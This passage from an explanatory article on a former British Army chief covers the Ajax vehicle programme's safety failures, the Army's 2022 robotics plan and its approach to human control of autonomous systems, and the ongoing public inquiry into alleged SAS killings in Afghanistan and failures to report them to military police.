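But Army Headquarters did control some of what went wrong. It pushed to keep the July 2020 date, which Sheldon heard described as "immovable" and which he blamed for compromises on safety. It also left the programme with a team equivalent to four full-time staff, even after government reviewers in April 2019 called extra people "critical". The programme got a full-time owner only in October 2021. Carleton-Smith ran the headquarters at the time, so these are the fairest criticisms of him over Ajax, though Sheldon does not show that he personally took either decision. Sheldon found no misconduct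 by anyone and attributed the failures to the institution. RUSI's *Lessons from the Ajax Programme* assigns responsibility more widely, to the ministry, the Army, the procurement body and industry, all of which had lost expertise through more than 15 years of abandoned armoured vehicle projects.

In February 2023 Sanders announced that Ajax had "turned a corner", Fiorenza reported in *Ajax armoured vehicle has turned a corner, according to UK MoD*. On 5 November 2025, more than five years late, the ministry declared the first vehicles ready for limited operations. Pollard had asked senior officers and officials in writing whether Ajax was safe, and they had told him it was. On 22 November about 30 soldiers on an exercise reported symptoms from noise and vibration, according to Pollard's statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). The ministry suspended training, and halted trials in December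 after another soldier fell ill, Markson (2026) reported in *MoD planning 'phased approach' to Ajax restart*. It later withdrew the declaration and removed the programme from the Army's control, according to UK Defence Journal's *Army withdraws Ajax IOC after ministers misled*.

Army investigators found several contributing causes but no single cause. Pollard told Parliament that a panel of 51 outside experts had agreed Ajax was safe if crews operated and maintained it within set limits, and had made 41 recommendations (Ministry of Defence, *The Armoured Cavalry Programme*, 2026). By September 2026 the ministry had accepted 227 vehicles, according to the Greek defence magazine article *Βρετανικό τεθωρακισμένο Ajax* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026).

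On 30 November 2026 the government published a second inquiry, by the engineer Jonathan Simcock, and added £2.2 billion to the Ajax budget. Simcock found that the vehicles had been "well short" of the quality needed for operations when the ministry declared them ready. Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026) reported that he found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers. Limited training has resumed.

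The Ajax budget is now about £8.5 billion (Lynch, 2026, *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*). That is more than £14 million for each of the 589 vehicles (Thomas, 2026, *British Army’s Ajax cost now exceeds £14m per vehicle*). The per-vehicle figure is not a purchase price, because most of the extra money pays for maintenance and support, which Pollard said the ministry had always planned to buy.

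Simcock recognised many of the faults that Sheldon had described, "despite a complete leadership crew change", in his words (Felstead, 2026, *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*). This makes it hard to treat Carleton-Smith as the cause, since he had left more than three years before the Army repeated the mistake. It also means that neither he nor his two successors got the Army to listen properly to the soldiers inside the vehicle.

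### The plan for robots

The Army was meanwhile planning to use machines for some of the fighting. In January 2022 it set out how in *British Army Approach to Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (British Army, 2022), a short plan marked as a draft. Staff had been working on the plan since at least March 2021, when Ebbutt's *British Army eyes new RAS strategy* reported that it still lacked official endorsement. Brigadier Matthew Cansdale, the Army's head of future force development, wrote the foreword. The wording is therefore the Army's and not Carleton-Smith's, but the plan gave dates for the kind of force he had described to reporters in 2020.

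It divides human-machine teams into stages according to how much the soldier has to do. In an "enhanced" team, soldiers use machines as tools within an existing unit and control them closely, which takes up much of their attention. In an "integrated" team, the Army designs the unit around people and machines together, and a soldier gives the machine a task without controlling every step. In a "supervised" team, the machine does the job better than a person could, and the person only oversees it. The Army expected to move from one stage to the next as the technology improved and soldiers came to trust it.

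The Army hoped to gain the extra combat mass that Carleton-Smith had promised reporters, with fewer people close to the enemy. It also hoped to improve its tempo, the speed at which a force can find a target, decide what to do and act, compared with its opponent. Machines would take over dangerous jobs, a principle described in the plan as "metal before flesh". The Army admitted that these advantages were "illustrative" until experiments had measured them.

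It also acknowledged that the teams would depend on reliable networks, and that a robot using more power for sensing and computing would run out of charge sooner. The limit on power was one reason the Army paired its robotics plan with one for batteries and hybrid engines, which Forces News described as part of Future Soldier. *Everyone is recce, everyone is strike* (2022), a post on the blog UK Armed Forces Commentary, described robotic systems as "nowhere near as mature" as the force in an earlier Army concept for 2035 would need.

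The plan treats trust more carefully than Carleton-Smith's speeches did. The Army wanted trust to be "optimised rather than simply maximised", because soldiers who trust a machine too much may rely on something they do not understand, while those who trust it too little will waste it. It added that regulators would have to trust soldiers, and the public to trust the regulators. Commanders would remain "wholly accountable" for what the machines did, every system would keep a "safety catch", and autonomy would never come at the expense of "meaningful human control".

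The Army did not define that control, although the supervised team most needed a definition. If a machine chooses and acts faster than its supervisor can follow, the supervisor may be able to stop it but will struggle to know when to do so. Holding the commander accountable establishes who is responsible for a mistake, but it does not make the mistake less likely.

Ajax is also a bad sign for the Army's testing of autonomous systems. The Army wanted to speed up these trials and called for "a significant cultural shift" to manage the risks of using prototypes in war. But it had just spent more than a year failing to act on reports that Ajax was making its crews ill, and a fault in an AI system can be much harder to notice than a vehicle that shakes.

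### The 2025 target

Under the plan, a light brigade would have its own robots by 2025, the Army would have brigades designed around them by 2030, and they would be in use throughout the division by 2035. Stronell (2022) reported that in April 2022 the Army chose 16 Air Assault Brigade, Carleton-Smith's old command, to go first.

The Army does not appear to have announced that the brigade met the target. The robotics page of the British Army's *Army of the Future* still describes the target as a future commitment. The target was also vague, which makes success hard to judge. An "enhanced" brigade might be one with a few more drones, and British units had drones by 2025. But the Army had also said that this brigade's machines would be "fully integrated into a tactical mesh network", which is a much harder standard, and there is no public evidence that the brigade met it. Carleton-Smith's prediction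 that human-machine teams would be commonplace by 2025 looks wrong, since his successors were still presenting them as something the Army had to build.

### What his successors kept

The Army revised its robotics plan before the first deadline had passed. In May 2025 it unveiled the mix of crewed, uncrewed and expendable systems that Walker has since urged on industry. Army Recognition's *UK Unveils New Land Warfare Concept* attributed the change to lessons from Ukraine. The 2022 plan had also called for large numbers of cheap machines, some of which it described as "sacrificial", but it allowed 13 years to spread them through a division. Walker wanted to double the Army's fighting power by 2027. Also in May 2025, the Army tried out Asgard in Estonia. This network uses AI to help find targets and pass them quickly to weapons, and is close to what Carleton-Smith had asked for in 2021.

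Much of Future Soldier survived too. Before the 2025 defence review, Pollard was still describing brigade combat teams with Ajax, Boxer and Challenger 3, according to UK Defence Journal's *British Army aims to enhance combat brigade capabilities*.

Carleton-Smith can claim much of the credit for that design, since his headquarters drew it up and it matches what he had argued for in public. He can claim less credit for the money, which ministers and the Treasury provided, and he could not have refused the cut in soldiers that came with it. The results depend even less on him, since a CGS serves for about four years and Ajax has been in development for 16.

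Carleton-Smith chose to make much of the plan depend on finding the enemy first. In July 2026 Pollard told Parliament that Ajax was still "at the heart" of the system the Army intends to use to find and strike targets.

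## The inquiry into special forces in Afghanistan: testimony and replies

The most serious allegation against Carleton-Smith is that, as Director Special Forces from 2012 to 2015, he failed to tell the Royal Military Police (RMP) about evidence that SAS soldiers had unlawfully killed Afghans. A public inquiry is examining the killings and what commanders did about them. As of early December 2026, it had published no findings.

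### The duty to report

The Armed Forces Act 2006 requires a British commanding officer to alert the service police if he learns of an allegation, or of circumstances, suggesting that someone under his command may have committed a serious offence. The duty applies even if he has no proof and does not believe the allegation, because the test is what a reasonable person would make of the information. The BBC's *SAS war crime evidence suppressed, inquiry hears* quotes Bruce Houlder KC, a former director of service prosecutions, as saying the law "imposed a very clear duty" to report suspected crimes, including murder.

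Whether a commander broke the law by not reporting killings is therefore a separate question from whether soldiers committed murder. He could be at fault even if the killings later proved lawful, and he could be blameless if nobody had told him about murders that did take place.

### What Panorama alleged

In July 2022, a month after Carleton-Smith stepped down as head of the Army, the BBC programme Panorama reported that one SAS unit had killed 54 people in suspicious circumstances during a six-month tour in 2010–11. It described the dead as detainees and unarmed men. Carleton-Smith was not yet Director Special Forces during that tour. Panorama claimed that he later failed to pass on evidence of war crimes, but did not accuse him of ordering the killings or taking part in them.

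The Ministry of Defence objected to the programme's "unjustified conclusions", according to Forces News' *Alleged SAS executions and claims of a cover-up*. The ministry also said that the military police had investigated and found too little evidence to prosecute. Lawyers for military witnesses have since accused the BBC of telling "a sensationalist and one-sided narrative" with "a blithe disregard for the context". The programme's makers reject the accusation.

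Carleton-Smith does not appear to have published a signed statement or given an interview about the claim. That should not count against him while the inquiry is still taking evidence.

### How the inquiry works

The government announced the Afghanistan inquiry in December 2022, after the programme and two court cases in which claimants argued that nobody had properly investigated the deaths. Lord Justice Sir Charles Haddon-Cave chairs the inquiry. It covers special forces raids from mid-2010 to mid-2013 that were intended to capture suspected insurgents, called "deliberate detention operations". That period includes only the early part of Carleton-Smith's time as Director.

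The chair has to establish whether special forces killed people unlawfully and, if so, whether the deaths formed a pattern. He must also judge how the ministry responded to concerns and whether the RMP investigated properly. He can criticise people, but a public inquiry cannot convict anyone or rule on legal liability. At the start of the proceedings, Carleton-Smith and his predecessor were named in connection with claims, which the inquiry had yet to test, that they had not informed the RMP.

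Military witnesses give their evidence about the raids in closed hearings, and the inquiry later publishes summaries with some extracts from the transcripts. Ciphers such as "N1466" replace names, and short paraphrases replace some of the secret passages. The inquiry held more restricted "Green Hearings" for witnesses who refused to speak with any military personnel in the room. These hearings excluded the lawyers representing other military witnesses, and those lawyers went to court over the arrangement. The Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Open Ruling on the Approach in Principle to Restricted Closed Hearings* records their argument that allegations this serious demand particularly high standards of openness and fairness. They have a point, since it is hard for witnesses to answer evidence that their lawyers have not heard.

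In June 2026 the chair allowed the media to report that the evidence concerned the SAS and its naval counterpart, the Special Boat Service (SBS), according to 5RB's *BBC successful in reporting restriction challenge at Afghanistan Inquiry*. But he refused to let the BBC name two senior officers. In the inquiry's *Open Ruling on the BBC's Further Application*, he called the request premature because he had not yet heard all the evidence, and cited a risk to national security. He will treat any speculation about who the officers are as a breach of his order.

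### N1466: "a conscious decision"

N1466 was the assistant chief of staff for operations at special forces headquarters in 2010–11. The inquiry's lead barrister, Oliver Glasgow KC, questioned him in a closed hearing in the summer of 2024, and the inquiry released a summary in December 2025.

N1466 said two things in the reports from Afghanistan began to trouble him in early 2011, according to the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Summary of N1466’s Evidence Heard During Concerns and Complaints Part 2*. The first was that soldiers were finding far fewer weapons than the number of people they killed. He accepted that this could happen innocently, for example when troops fired into a building to suppress an enemy inside, but he was worried that it kept happening. He thought it "extremely unlikely" that a second fighter could have picked up a dead man's rifle and used it before soldiers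 shot him too.

The second concerned men who had already surrendered. Soldiers would take a detainee back into a compound to help search it, partly because he would know where any bombs were. N1466 said special forces had done this for at least a year and a half without trouble. Then, in January and February 2011, reports began to describe detainees reaching for weapons during the search and soldiers shooting them dead. He pointed out that these men were under British protection and that soldiers were supposed to watch them throughout.

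In April 2011 N1466 commissioned a review of recent SAS operations, which he said looked "startlingly bad". He testified that he took this and other evidence to the director and told him there was "a strong potential of criminal behaviour". The director did not inform the police but ordered an internal review of the unit's tactics. The SAS officer who carried it out spoke only to other members of the regiment and accepted their accounts. N1466 told the inquiry that the director had made "a conscious decision" to cover the matter up and that the review was "a little fake exercise". The director did not respond to the BBC's request for comment.

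N1466 also said that another former director "clearly knew there was a problem in Afghanistan" and failed to act. That director told the BBC that he refuted the allegations and would respond in full to each of them in his evidence to the inquiry. He said that none of his senior commanders had raised concerns or produced evidence of unlawful killings while he was in charge, and that he knew of no allegation or evidence to refer to the RMP. The inquiry's rules forbid naming either director.

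Nothing published so far settles that disagreement. N1466 is an important witness because he saw the reports as they arrived and was senior enough to raise his concerns at the most senior level. In an earlier release of evidence, another senior officer alleged that SAS soldiers held a "golden pass" that let them murder people without being punished. The BBC's *SAS had golden pass to get away with murder, inquiry told* described that officer as one of several who had raised concerns in 2011.

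His account also reflects badly on himself, so it is harder to dismiss as an attempt to shift blame. He did not go to the RMP until January 2015, nearly four years after he first raised his concerns, and called this "a matter of great regret". He said he had feared being ostracised and passed over for promotion. He said people had died unnecessarily in the meantime, and mentioned two toddlers shot in bed beside their parents. They were shot during an SAS raid in Nimruz province in August 2012. The parents died, and the boys survived with grave wounds. According to the BBC, nobody reported the raid to the military police.

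N1466's account warrants caution because he was recalling conversations from 13 years earlier, and his claim of a cover-up depends on his reading of another man's motives. He said he found on returning to headquarters in 2014 that the problem had continued into at least 2013, but he had held posts outside special forces in between, so he probably learned much of this from others. He also came from the SBS, which had its own quarrel with the SAS. He denied having "some sort of axe to grind", according to Dawn's *Ex-officer tells inquiry UK military committed ‘war crimes’ in Afghanistan* (2025).

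Richard Williams, a former commanding officer of 22 SAS, complained that the inquiry had released statements critical of the soldiers but not statements from the commanders on the ground. The former veterans minister Johnny Mercer also said context was missing. Forces News' *Special forces chief made 'conscious' choice to cover up war crimes* reported both objections. The Ministry of Defence said it would wait for the outcome of the inquiry before commenting further.

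### N2252: the fear of disrupting operations

N2252, who was chief of staff in the same headquarters from early 2010 until late 2011, gave a different view. He too gave his evidence in the summer of 2024, and it became public in May 2026.

According to the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Summary of N2252's Evidence Heard During Concerns and Complaints Part 2*, N2252 said he had thought at the time that the deaths resulted from lawful self-defence, and had never heard talk of soldiers planting weapons or falsifying records. He admired the director he worked for and described him as open to challenge. But he also remembered a colleague's email of February 2011 warning that the way staff were writing up the raids "will not bear scrutiny in years to come". He thought this might have referred to text copied from one statement to another, or to commanders investigating incidents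 on their own operations.

N2252 believed that the director had not gone to the RMP because an investigation would have taken soldiers away from hunting bomb-makers. He said more bombs would then have gone off, and more British soldiers would have died or lost their legs. He also said the men would have taken an investigation to mean "we don't believe you". He questioned the neutrality of the SBS, calling it "not a disinterested party" and recalling some "sniping" at the SAS, according to Forces News' *Inquiry hears SAS war crime allegations not referred to RMP*. He thought an internal review could be quick and would "send a signal". The review took a week and found no criminal wrongdoing, according to the BBC's *SAS troops accused of war crimes not referred to police*.

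N2252 belonged to neither regiment, so he had less of a stake in their rivalry than N1466, but he had little experience of these raids and relied on junior officers to explain the reports to him. The two men disagree about the director's motives but agree that the director chose an internal review instead of going to the police. N2252's explanation makes that choice easier to understand, but it does not make it lawful, because the duty to report applies even when a unit is busy.

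### Operation Northmoor

The RMP began its main investigation, Operation Northmoor, in March 2014. It examined 675 allegations about British operations in Afghanistan. These included abuse of detainees as well as unlawful killing, so not all of them were allegations of murder by the SAS. The investigation closed in July 2019 without referring anyone for prosecution.

A separate investigation, Operation Cestro, concerned a raid at Loy Bagh in Helmand on 18 October 2012, in which a soldier shot dead a boy of 12 and three teenagers. Their families said they had been unarmed and drinking tea. The RMP referred the soldier to prosecutors on suspicion of murder, and two others over their conduct afterwards. In 2015 prosecutors decided there was not enough evidence to charge any of them.

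The inquiry asked Alan Pughsley, a former chief constable of Kent, to assess both investigations. He considered Cestro broadly sound but judged Northmoor a failed investigation, with poor leadership, poor record-keeping and too few resources. He also criticised the initial delays in referring allegations to the police. Northmoor had treated two people as suspects for a time but never arrested them. Pughsley called its closure "inappropriate and premature" because investigators were still interviewing Afghan witnesses.

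His report is preliminary and does not find that anyone killed unlawfully, as the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan explains in *Independent Report finds serious failings in Royal Military Police investigation*. But if he is right about Northmoor, the absence of prosecutions is weak evidence of what happened on the raids. The ministry relied on that absence when it answered Panorama, although it accepted in 2022 that Northmoor should have started earlier.

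Northmoor's first lead investigator, Captain Jason Wright, repeatedly complained that his superiors would not let him pursue special forces witnesses or seize evidence. Special forces also obstructed attempts to obtain a server holding the SAS's operational paperwork, according to the BBC's *Closure of SAS investigation was premature, inquiry told*.

### The hearings of October and November 2026

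Just before the inquiry began three weeks of public hearings on the military police, the ministry disclosed 97 million files that it should have found earlier, and admitted a "regrettable failure" (Overton, 2026, *MoD admits ‘regrettable failure’ after 97 million files found*, published by the campaign group Action on Armed Violence). The chair called the discovery "troubling and regrettable" (Barker, 2026, *SAS war crimes inquiry faces another setback*).

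In October a military police investigator alleged that senior officers had obstructed the murder investigation and prevented the examination of key evidence, according to *Military police investigator accuses senior officers of obstructing SAS murder inquiry* (Overton, 2026). The campaign group that published the article also reported that most of the SAS personnel approached by the inquiry refused to answer questions. Their refusal, which is not evidence of guilt, makes the inquiry rely more on documents and on headquarters officers who were not at the raids.

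The photographs released on 10 November show the aftermath of two SAS raids in Helmand in 2011, in which 17 Afghans died, the youngest aged 14 and 15. Glasgow told the inquiry that many of the dead appeared to have head wounds and that several lay with their heads on pillows. He said the pictures might be evidence of war crimes and seemed to contradict the SAS's reports that the Taliban had fired first. The fullest account is in *Photographs from UK inquiry appear to show Afghans shot in their beds* (2026), from the World Socialist Web Site, a partisan source. It dates the raids to 7 and 9 February. The first appears to be the one that made N1466 suspicious, with nine men dead and three weapons reported. Both raids took place before Carleton-Smith became Director.

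A former military police investigator acknowledged that nobody had previously sent the photographs to experts, according to News Made Clear's *Afghanistan inquiry releases SAS raid photos not previously sent for expert tests* (2026). The World Socialist Web Site reported that Lieutenant Colonel John Harvey, who had been in overall charge of Northmoor, admitted depriving a war crimes investigation of potentially valuable information.

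Specialists in pathology, ballistics, blood patterns and injuries are now studying pictures from selected raids. They first examine the images independently, answer a standard set of questions about each raid and compare the pictures with the SAS's paperwork. They then meet to agree how far the images support the official account, and with how much confidence. Other specialists check their work. The inquiry is also checking whether the same weapon appears in pictures from different raids, which could indicate that soldiers had planted it, according to the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Inquiry Newsletter Update March 2026* (2026).

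Photographs are not affected by faulty memory or regimental rivalry, as testimony can be, but they cannot show what happened before the shooting or what a general in London knew about it. The chair has said that he will reach no conclusions until he has heard all the evidence and the closing statements. The newly found files will probably delay his conclusions further.
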